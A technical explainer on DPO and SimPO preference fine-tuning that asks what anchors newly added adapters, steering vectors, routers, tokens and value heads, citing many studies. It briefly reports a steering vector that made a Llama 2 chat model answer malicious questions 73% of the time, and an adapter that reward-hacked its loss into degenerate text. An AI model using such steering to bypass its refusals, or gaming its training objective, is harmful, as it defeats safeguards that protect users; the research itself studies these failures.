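# What anchors newly added components during preference fine-tuning

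## Preference fine-tuning, the reference policy and the parts it may not cover

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Developers collect prompts, take two responses to each, and ask a person or another model which is better. Training then widens the gap in probability between the better responses and the worse ones. Most methods keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the *reference policy*. The loss (the number that training reduces) depends on how the trained model's probabilities differ from the copy's. This is meant to keep the model from moving further than the comparisons warrant.

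Developers often add new parts to a model around the time of preference fine-tuning, such as a small adapter, a router that picks among several expert models, or a token that calls a calculator. The pretrained model had none of these, so the frozen reference copy may contain nothing to compare them with. Few researchers have directly asked what, if anything, keeps such a part near a sensible state during preference training.

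### From pairs of responses to a loss

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The letter $\pi$ stands for *policy*, the usual reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) writes the preference data $\mathcal{D}$ as triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, the winning response and the losing response.

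The step from comparisons to a loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that people pick the higher-scoring response more often the larger its lead:

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Real judgements are less consistent. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people's preferences can be circular, which no set of scores can reproduce, and that annotators disagree with one another. The losses described here still assume the model.

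The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. This ambiguity is harmless for a method that never has to output a reward, but less so for a component that does.

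The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers first train a reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, by minimizing $-\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Then they train the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

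The average now runs over prompts from the data and responses that the policy generates. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as they diverge, and the coefficient $\beta>0$ sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and the penalty preserves variety where the policy might otherwise collapse onto single high-reward answers. Raheja and Pochhi note that without the penalty, the best policy under this objective gives probability 1 to the top-scoring response and 0 to everything else.

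Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods, works through the derivation line by line. It starts from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

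The best policy is the reference, reweighted. Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In practice $Z(x)$ is out of reach, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out as soon as one subtracts one response's reward from another's, and a difference is all that Bradley–Terry requires. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and the probability of the recorded choices becomes a function of the policy itself. Its negative logarithm is the DPO loss:

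$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

The margin $m$ is the amount by which the winner outscores the loser. At the first step the policy and reference are normally identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training raises the winner's log-probability by 1 and lowers the loser's by 3, then with $\beta=0.1$ the margin is $0.1\times(1+3)=0.4$ and the loss falls to 0.51. The loss would also fall to 0.51 if the winner's log-probability dropped by 1 and the loser's by 5. Lambert describes this pattern, in which both fall but the loser falls further, as one of DPO's core issues.

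The reference supplies two numbers per pair, $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ and $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. In standard DPO they never change, so a developer can compute them in advance, store them and unload the frozen model, which Lambert suggests as a way to save memory. These numbers affect how heavily each pair counts in the gradient. None of the reference's weights or internal states reach the trained model, which matters more for added components than anything else in the derivation.

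It also matters when the developer makes the copy. Rafailov and colleagues use the model after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which it learns to imitate good responses. If no such model exists, they first fine-tune one on the winning responses. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely available implementation, defaults to the model's state just before DPO training starts, according to its documentation. So if developers added and trained a part at an earlier stage, the copy includes the trained part. If they add it just before preference training, the copy includes only an untrained version, and if they take the copy from an older model, it lacks the part entirely.

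### Training without a reference

Some losses do without the frozen copy. The standard example is SimPO, by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy being trained:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-\gamma\big)\Big],\qquad a(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,|y|$$

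Here $a(y)$ is that average, and $\gamma>0$ is a target margin, the winner's intended lead over the loser. Meng and colleagues generally got good results with a target margin of 0.5 to 1.5 and a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5. Their $\beta$ is on a different scale from DPO's because it multiplies a per-token average rather than a sum.

Dropping the reference copy saves some memory and time, but the main motive was that DPO trains the ratio of the model's probabilities to the copy's, while the model generates text using only its own. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, a DPO-trained model gave the preferred response the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

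*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the common concern that a model trained without a reference has more freedom to collapse or drift, and that the margin and length normalization only partly compensate. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking, where the model reaches a low loss but produces degenerate text, is possible in principle. With proper tuning they saw none, and the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small even though the loss did not penalize it. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of large models.

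Later results do not show that dropping the reference hurts SimPO on chat benchmarks. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) compared methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model using AlpacaEval, a test that uses a judge model to compare answers with a baseline's and corrects for length. DPO won 24.3% of comparisons and SimPO 30.7%. HyPO, the study's own method, keeps a reference and repairs the mismatch, and it scored highest at 34.7%. A good chat model evidently doesn't need a reference, though keeping one need not hurt. But these scores measure whole models, and a chat benchmark could easily miss a problem in one small part.

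### What developers add, and how a reference could reach it

The reference policy contributes only the probabilities of whole responses, so it can constrain a new component only through that component's effect on the text. Common additions fall into four groups, based on how much the reference can constrain them: components with a neutral setting, components that make a hidden choice, new tokens, and components with their own output.

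A *neutral setting* is a value of the added part at which the whole model behaves exactly as it did without it. The LoRA adapter is the best-known case. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and add to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

$$h=W_0x+BAx$$

where $x$ is now the layer's input and $h$ its output. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than either dimension. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, a rank of 4 cut the file that developers must save for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. $A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero, which makes $BA$ zero and leaves the model unchanged at the first step.

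A steering vector is even smaller than an adapter. It is a single vector $v$ that developers add to the model's internal activations at some layer, without changing any weights, to push the output towards a trait such as truthfulness or a certain persona. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains $v$ with a DPO-style loss, starting from $v = 0$, and uses the same model without the vector as the reference. The reference covers an adapter or a steering vector about as well as it can cover any new part, because each acts only through token probabilities and switching it off recovers the old model exactly.

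Some methods have a neutral setting available but don't use it. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) starts its steering vector from random values so that it has a strong effect from the beginning. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reference out of the loss's log-ratios, although one was available, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also trains steering vectors with the SimPO objective.

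A *router* is a small network that selects which expert, adapter or model processes a token or a prompt. The router in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has a linear layer that turns the final hidden state (the vector from which a model computes its next token) into one weight per expert model. The expert with the highest weight helps produce the next token.

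The router's choice of expert, $z$, leaves no direct trace in the text. The loss uses $\pi(y\mid x,z)$, the probability of the response given that choice, and has no term for $z$ itself. Two routers that send a prompt to different experts therefore receive the same loss if they produce the same probabilities for $y_w$ and $y_l$. Putting an older router into the frozen copy changes little, because DPO does not compare the two routers' choices. There is also often no neutral setting to use as a default, since a router has to send each token somewhere.

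New tokens come in two kinds. A *control token* selects a mode of operation. *Thinkless* (2025), for example, uses one for long reasoning and another for brief answers. A *tool token* stands for an external program such as a calculator. *ToolkenGPT* (2023) learns an embedding, the vector that represents a token inside the model, for each tool and adds these embeddings to a frozen language model. The model can then call a tool by generating its token, just as it would generate a word.

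Unlike a routing decision, a new token appears in the response, so its probability enters the loss. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) explains that the original model has no entry for the token in its lookup table and no row for it in its output layer. As the reference, the original model therefore gives the token a probability of effectively zero. The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so one such token makes the whole sum minus infinity. Raheja and Pochhi state more generally that DPO's implicit reward is undefined where the reference gives zero probability and poorly calibrated where it gives very little.

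Copying the model after enlarging its vocabulary avoids the infinity. According to *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026), developers usually start new embeddings at the average of the existing vocabulary or at random, and leave the rest to fine-tuning. A reference copied before that fine-tuning ties each new token to whatever probability its starting vector happened to produce. If developers teach the model to use the token before copying the model, the reference is sensible and the token is no longer much of a special case.

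When both responses in a preference pair open with the same control token, the token's terms cancel in the DPO margin, so the pair gives no direct signal about when to use it. Under SimPO, the terms cancel only if the responses are equally long, because the loss divides each response's log-probability by its length.

The last group contains parts that don't output text. A *value head* is a small output layer that turns the model's hidden state into a predicted reward. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual reward model this way, as a fine-tuned language model with one linear layer on top that produces a single number. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step, needs a similar part, a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. Liu and colleagues count the critic as part of PPO's extra overhead. Plain DPO needs neither a separate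 reward model nor a critic.

A reference policy provides nothing to compare a predicted reward with. If training the reward head also alters the layers beneath it, a penalty on text may restrain those layers, but the head itself can change by any amount without affecting token probabilities. Preference comparisons don't fully determine the predicted reward either, because under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier projects normalized rewards to an average of zero, which is a kind of anchor that doesn't depend on a reference policy.

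### Three views, and the evidence available

There are three views on what this means for training. The first is that the reference policy already covers added components, because a component can do harm only through the text it helps produce, and the loss compares that text's probability with its probability under the reference. The second is that failures concentrate in whatever the reference does not cover, so a new router or value head fails before the rest of the model does. The third is that the missing reference does not matter, and the form of the loss determines whether a component stays near its initial values.

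Direct experiments are rare. A good one would add a component to a model, run preference training with and without an anchor on that component, and measure the component separately from the model's text. Xiong and colleagues, who use a new router and a DPO-style loss, come closest. Most other evidence is indirect, and each kind tends to favor a different conclusion.

The evidence for control tokens and value heads comes largely from reinforcement learning, where the model trains on responses it has just written. A slight bias towards one mode therefore changes the next batch of training data, which can strengthen the bias. *Thinkless* documents a control-token collapse of this kind. DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs has no such feedback loop, so these studies may well overstate the danger there.

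Much of the evidence on routers comes from mixture-of-experts models, which have had routers since pretraining. Those routers already work well when preference training begins, while a newly initialized one may not, so their stability is weak evidence that a new router would be stable. Studies of new tokens and adapters often use ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which has no losing responses. Those that do can show how much the starting point matters, but not what happens to a new component when the loss lowers the probability of some responses.

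## The view that the reference already covers added components: adapters and steering vectors

DPO compares the outputs of the trained model and the frozen copy, not their individual layers, so it treats an adapter the same way as the original layers even though the adapter has no counterpart in the frozen copy. An adapter that pushes the model towards strange text will usually also change the probabilities of the recorded responses, and the loss depends on those probabilities.

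For an adapter or a steering vector, a reference without the new part also costs almost nothing to obtain.

### Switching the adapter off

With an explicit strength $\alpha$, a LoRA layer computes

$$h=W_0x+\alpha BAx$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 switches the adapter off. Because $B$ starts at zero, the model begins identical to its switched-off version, and with that version as the reference the DPO margin is 0 on every pair. The gradients show why only one factor starts at zero. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. Then

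$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial B}=\alpha\,g\,(Ax)^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A}=\alpha\,B^\top g\,x^\top$$

At the first step, the second expression is zero and the first generally isn't, so the update changes $B$ but not $A$. If both factors started at zero, neither would ever change.

$B$ can also return to 0 at any point during training, so the reference remains one of the policies that the adapter can produce. The adapter can match it exactly if the comparisons provide no reason to depart from it. Full fine-tuning has this property too, but a new router usually doesn't.

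A developer can thus get the reference probabilities by running the same model with the adapter off, without loading a second copy. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that diagnoses faults in cloud software. They used Hugging Face's DPO trainer, whose documentation mentions adapter models that keep no standalone reference model, and they describe their reference as the base model without the adapter. For most training pairs, they cut off the model's own reasoning partway, let the model continue it many times, and paired a continuation that reached a better diagnosis with one that reached a worse diagnosis.

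The result looks like what we would expect from an anchored adapter. On three datasets, the average share of fully correct diagnoses rose from 20% to 33% with the prompt unchanged. In one incident, the untrained model mentioned the faulty machine in seven of eight responses but chose it in only one, while the trained model chose it in all eight. The adapter seems to have changed the final decision but left the preceding analysis largely unchanged. However, the ablations by Lee and colleagues vary the prompt and the kinds of preference pair while always keeping the reference, so they show that the usual practice works but not that it works because of the reference.

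### Copying the model after a supervised warm-up

Many added components cannot be switched off. For these, developers commonly add the component, train it on good responses with supervised learning, and freeze a copy of the whole model before starting DPO. This extends the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues to models with new components. The frozen copy's probabilities are then a sensible baseline, even if the pretrained model could not have produced them.

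With an adapter, the reference can be either the model with the adapter as it stood before DPO or the base model with the adapter switched off. These differ if the adapter has already had some training. Hugging Face's trainer can continue training such an adapter, and going by the wording of its documentation, the default reference includes the adapter as it stood before DPO.

Suppose the warm-up raised the winner's log-probability by 20 and the loser's by 15. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin before any preference training is $0.1\times(20-15)=0.5$ if the reference has the adapter off, and 0 if the reference uses a copy of the warmed-up adapter. If DPO then undid the warm-up, the model would move back toward the adapter-off reference and away from the copy. A developer who wants to keep what the adapter learned in the warm-up therefore needs the copy as the reference.

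A frozen copy of the model after warm-up also preserves the warm-up's mistakes. If every arithmetic answer in the imitation data includes a calculator call, the frozen model will give the calculator token a high probability in such answers, and DPO will measure any later drop in calculator use as a departure from the reference. The preference pairs then have to supply enough evidence to overcome that learned tendency.

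### Steering vectors with a reference and without one

Steering vectors offer the nearest thing to a direct contest, because two groups trained them with preference losses and took opposite views of the reference. Cao and colleagues kept it. Their method, Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO), minimizes

$$-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(d\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

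Here $\pi_0$ is the reference model, without the vector, and $\pi_{dv}$ is the same model with $d$ times the vector $v$ added to the activations at one layer. Training sets $d$ to $+1$ or $-1$ at random for each batch. When $d=-1$, the sign inside the loss flips, so subtracting the vector should make the model favor the response that adding it disfavors.

Adding one vector to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model raised the share of malicious questions it answered from 0% to 73%, and subtracting the vector cut the success rate of a known attack from 16% to 0%. Steering hardly affected the model's general knowledge. Cao and colleagues added and subtracted four vectors for personas such as power-seeking and tested the model on 1,710 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model scored 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with it, differences well within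 the sampling error of a test that size.

The first view predicts large changes where the preference pairs require them and almost none elsewhere. But the rival vectors in these experiments came from averaging differences between activations, with no preference loss, so the comparison supports training the vector but can't isolate the effect of the reference.

Wu and colleagues argue that the reference hinders steering. The unsteered model would rarely write the responses that steering aims to produce, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, so keeping the model close to the reference makes those responses less likely.

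Suppose the unsteered model gives the steered response a log-probability of $-300$ and the plain response $-100$. BiPO's margin starts at 0 because the loss subtracts this gap of 200. If training narrows the gap by 40, the margin at $\beta=0.1$ is 4 and the loss is down to 0.02, so the gradient is small. But the plain response is still ahead by 160, so the model will keep writing plain responses. A loss on the model's own probabilities would continue to raise the steered response relative to the plain one. The argument therefore has force when the aim is to make the model do something unusual, but a developer worried about drift would benefit from the early stop.

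Their alternative, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), builds on SimPO. With the vector added, it trains on the margin

$$\Delta^{+}=w\,a_v(y_w)-a_v(y_l),\qquad w=\max\big(\log\pi_0(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y_w\mid x),\,1\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the steered response, $y_l$ the plain one, and $a_v$ the average log-probability per token with the vector in place. The unsteered model $\pi_0$ hasn't quite gone away, since it sets the weight $w$. In the example above $w$ would be 200. The less likely the steered response was to begin with, the harder the loss pushes towards it, which is the reverse of an anchor. A second term removes from the activations whatever lies along the vector's direction and trains the model in that state to prefer the plain response. RePS also multiplies the vector by a random strength during training, between 2 and 20 on the Gemma 2 models.

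Wu and colleagues tested the methods on AxBench, a steering benchmark. In each task, the steered model has to work a concept, such as terms related to online gambling, into answers to unrelated questions. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its fluency and how well it follows the instruction, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The table gives overall scores for steering vectors and rank-4 LoRA adapters on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The language-modelling loss trains the vectors and adapters to reproduce the steered responses.

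| Training loss | Vector, 2B | Vector, 9B | LoRA, 2B | LoRA, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO, with reference | 0.199 | 0.217 | 0.149 | 0.209 |
| Language modelling | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.710 | 0.578 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.798 | 0.631 |

Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.698 on the 2B model and 1.075 on the 9B model. On a 27B Gemma 3, the RePS vector scored 1.269, the language-modelling vector 1.228 and prompting 1.547. Wu and colleagues did not test BiPO on the larger models because it had done so badly on the small ones.

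BiPO's scores are low, but RePS differs from it in at least five ways: the missing reference ratio, the averaging over tokens, the weight $w$, the separate treatment of the negative direction and the random strengths. The last difference alone may explain most of the gap, since BiPO trained at a fixed strength of 1. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports that the language-modelling loss at that fixed strength scored 0.072 on the 2B model and 0.024 on the 9B. With random strengths, the same loss reached 0.663 and 0.788. So at a fixed strength, BiPO, which uses a reference, outscored a loss without one. The figures come from separate studies with separate tuning, so this is weak evidence for the reference, but it means BiPO's low score can't count as evidence against it.

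Dropping the reference could also do harm that the overall score doesn't show. The harm can't be extreme, because the score is a harmonic mean, and RePS could not have scored well if it had wrecked fluency. But the evaluation uses the best strength for each concept, so the score leaves out damage at other strengths. When the strength is too high, vectors trained with either reference-free loss lead to incoherent text. With a RePS vector for enjoyable experiences at a strength of 40, the model answered a question about drying herbs with a run-on string of joyful phrases, and with the language-modelling vector it produced mostly repeated words and commas.

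*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports a harsher test on a short set of grade-school math problems. The unsteered 9B model solved 93.0% of them. With a vector applied to every token, it solved 4.2% if the vector was trained with a SimPO-type loss and 8.6% if it was trained with a language-modelling loss. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a model must bring up an unrelated concept in a math answer, but prompting for the concept lowered accuracy by only about 4 points. Vectors trained to act on just four tokens of the prompt kept accuracy at 66.8% and 68.4%.

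Where the vector acts thus mattered far more than which of the two losses trained it. Neither loss contains a reference ratio, so the experiment can't show whether adding one would have preserved the model's arithmetic. The flat MMLU scores from Cao and colleagues suggest that it might have, but their vectors adjusted a persona at a strength of 1, on a different model and a different test, and did not force casinos into every answer.

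### What an adapter learns without a reference

If the reference protects an adapter, an adapter trained without a reference should be prone to reward hacking. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) makes this unusually easy to examine, because each number its adapter outputs has a readable label. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a short description, such as "Code comments" or "Paragraph beginnings".

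The adapter reads the activations at layer 12 and outputs an adjustment for each feature. Positive values strengthen a feature, negative values weaken it, and values whose magnitude is below a learned threshold become zero. The rest of the model stays frozen. The adapter's weights start within a millionth of zero, so the model begins almost exactly at its neutral setting. Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter on Gemma 2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using the SimPO loss plus a penalty that keeps most adjustments at zero. This setup had nearly everything the first view recommends except a reference in the loss.

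A language model sorted the features into categories. Style features covered punctuation, lists and markup, and alignment features covered topics such as honesty, ethics and safety. In the 2B model, training raised style features from 19% to about half of all active features, a 155% increase, and reduced alignment features from 23% to 13%, a 44% decrease. In the 9B model, the style share rose by 256% and the alignment share fell by 54%.

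More activity doesn't prove that style features lowered the loss. To find out, Ferrao and colleagues cancelled the trained adapter's adjustments to one category at a time and measured the SimPO loss again:

| Condition | SimPO loss, 2B | SimPO loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without alignment adjustments | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without style adjustments | 5.12 | 3.21 |

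In the 2B model, cancelling the style adjustments removed 58% of the improvement from training, while cancelling the alignment adjustments removed 1%. Style seems to serve as a proxy for quality in that model. In the 9B model, the figures were 21% and 6%, which is the same pattern but much weaker.

A second experiment weakens the 9B case further. Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not change style features. The 2B adapter plateaued at a loss of 3.90, but the 9B adapter reached 2.62, nearly as low as before. Changing style features was an easy way for the larger model to reach a low loss, but not the only way.

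The labels warrant caution because the automatic classifier agreed only moderately with a human annotator, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.76. Also, although the full adapter left fewer alignment features active, the models' truthfulness scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose slightly, from 55.8 to 56.1 for the 2B model and from 61.0 to 62.1 for the 9B.

Training severely damaged the models' text. On AlpacaEval, the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and the 2B model's from 8.5% to 1.0%. In one sample, the adapted model ran nearly all its words together without spaces. The 9B model's score on a grade-school math benchmark dropped from 75.7 to zero. This is a clear case of reward hacking, because training had gone very well as measured by the loss. Style explains only part of the damage, since the 9B adapter without style features still won just 5.6% of comparisons.

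Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the missing KL penalty is the cause. They suggest that without it, the adapter drives style features to extreme values and overwrites the content that coherent text needs. They report that lowering the learning rate did not meaningfully help. Their explanation is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because all the adapters they compare use SimPO, which has no KL penalty.

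Some of their own results point to other causes. Full fine-tuning of the 9B model with SimPO left its math score at 77.8, so the absence of a reference was not enough to cause collapse. An earlier version of the 2B adapter, also trained without a reference, scored 44.1 on the math benchmark, compared with 7.1 for the final version, at almost the same loss (2.60 against 2.58). The two versions differed in their sparse autoencoder and in whether the adapter could push a feature's value below zero. The adapter's design can evidently matter a great deal even when the preference loss is held fixed.

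DPO might not have prevented the collapse either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the KL penalty applies to text that the policy has just written. Words run together without spaces are very unlikely under the original model, so that penalty would have been large. DPO measures the ratio to the reference only on the two recorded responses to each prompt, which don't include garbled text. If training lowers the probability of both responses, the lost probability has to go to other text, and the DPO loss has no term for where it goes. This gap affects the whole model as much as the adapter, so it doesn't show that new parts are special, but it does mean that the reference constrains the adapter less than "the reference covers the adapter" suggests.

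### Where output comparisons fall short

The adapter-off reference needs a neutral setting, but developers sometimes have good reasons to start training from a different one. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains a steering vector's strength and direction together, starting both away from zero. For a model whose activations have $n$ entries, it uses its analysis to recommend initial direction entries of about $1/\sqrt n$ and an initial strength of about $\sqrt n$. This gives the vector's contribution entries of ordinary size from the first step. In the experiments, fairly large initial strengths gave the best concept scores.

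If such a vector were trained with DPO using the unsteered model as the reference, the policy would already differ from the reference at the start of training. Using a copy of the initial policy instead would include the random vector in the reference, so training would measure drift from a model that nobody wanted.

The comparison between the steered model and the reference also covers only the strengths used in training, which are $+1$ and $-1$ in BiPO. Cao and colleagues also apply their vectors at $+2$ and $-2$ for a stronger effect, but the training loss never measured the model's behavior at those strengths.

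Finally, many internal states produce the same outputs. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $M$,

$$(BM)(M^{-1}A)=BA$$

Multiplying every entry of $B$ by 10 and dividing every entry of $A$ by 10 leaves the probability of every response unchanged. Any loss on outputs is therefore the same for both versions, with or without a reference, though a penalty on the weights could differ.

The difference doesn't affect the text the model writes today, but it matters as soon as training continues. By the gradient formulas above, the rescaled adapter has a gradient for $B$ one tenth as large and a gradient for $A$ ten times as large. Under plain gradient descent, the part of the next change in $BA$ that comes from moving $B$ shrinks a hundredfold, and the part from moving $A$ grows a hundredfold. Comparing outputs with any reference would not distinguish the two adapters, yet they would move in different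 directions on the same batch. In a router, a hidden difference of this kind can cause problems sooner, for example by sending far more work to the most expensive model.

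## The view that failure gathers in the uncovered part: the FusionRoute router

Xiong and colleagues give the most direct report of a failure in a part that the reference model does not cover. They found that ordinary preference training often damaged the small routing layer in their system, FusionRoute.

### How FusionRoute chooses and corrects an expert

FusionRoute generates text using several language models together. In its Llama 3 version, three 8-billion-parameter models serve as experts in mathematics, code and instruction-following, and their parameters stay fixed. A fourth model, which starts as a copy of the instruction-following expert, takes the prompt and the text so far as input. It predicts the next token from its final hidden state $h$, and a linear routing layer $W$ uses the same $h$ to give each expert a weight, $w=Wh$. Hidden states in a Llama model of this size have 4,096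 entries, so with three experts $W$ has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the fourth model.

At each step the system takes the expert with the largest weight and adds the two models' log-probabilities:

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{final}}=\log\pi_{\mathrm{LM}}+\log\pi_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i w_i$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the fourth model's own prediction, and the system outputs the token with the highest sum. Suppose the chosen expert gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "9" a probability of 0.4, while the fourth model gives them 0.2 and 0.7. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the products are 0.12 for "7" and 0.28 for "9", so the system outputs "9" instead of the expert's top choice.

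Training starts with a supervised phase on 200,000 examples of mathematics, code and instructions. The fourth model learns to predict the next token, and a separate routing loss trains it and $W$ to favor the right expert:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{route}}=-\sum_{t\in S}\sum_i w_{i,t}\,\log\pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The set $S$ contains only the positions where the experts' top choices differ. The experts usually all agree on punctuation and common function words, and these tokens would otherwise outweigh the few that show which expert is better. During this phase the choice is soft, so every expert contributes in proportion to its weight. The system uses the hard maximum only when it generates text.

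### Preference training with the expert as a fixed bias

The supervised phase doesn't teach the fourth model to correct an expert's mistakes. For that, Xiong and colleagues use 100,000 preference pairs and a modified DPO loss with the margin

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{LM}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{LM}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+b\right],\qquad b=\log\pi_{\mathrm{exp}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{exp}}(y_l\mid x)$$

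The reference is the fourth model as it was after the supervised phase, and $\pi_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the probability of the response under the chosen experts. No gradient passes through $b$, so the experts act as a fixed bias in the loss.

The bias concentrates training on the pairs that the experts get wrong. In ordinary DPO the margin starts at 0, so every pair starts with half the maximum gradient weight. With the bias and $\beta=0.1$, a pair with $b=50$ starts at a margin of 5 and has under 1% of the maximum weight, while a pair with $b=-50$ has over 99%. But $b$ is a sum over tokens, so it also depends on length. If an expert gives every token a log-probability of $-0.5$, a 300-token winner and a 200-token loser produce $b=-50$ regardless of their quality.

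The reference covers only the language-model part. When annotators prefer each response in a pair equally often, the loss is lowest at $m=0$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{LM}}$ has moved just far enough from the reference to cancel $b$. So when the preferences carry no information, the loss anchors the combined system to the fourth model working alone, with the experts' contribution removed.

### The claim about the routing layer

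Xiong and colleagues report that applying the preference loss to everything trainable, including $W$, often led to "unstable or degenerate routing behavior", in which the layer overfitted to the preference signal and lost its ability to select the right expert.

Their remedy has two parts. They keep $W$ out of the preference loss, which then updates only the language-model part. That alone would not protect the routing, because $w=Wh$ and preference training changes $h$. They therefore mix the preference pairs with 100,000 supervised examples, on which the routing layer also trains, so that it can keep up with the changing hidden states. (Their printed algorithm gives these examples the language-modelling loss, which doesn't reach $W$, but the accompanying text calls it the routing loss, which is presumably what they used.)

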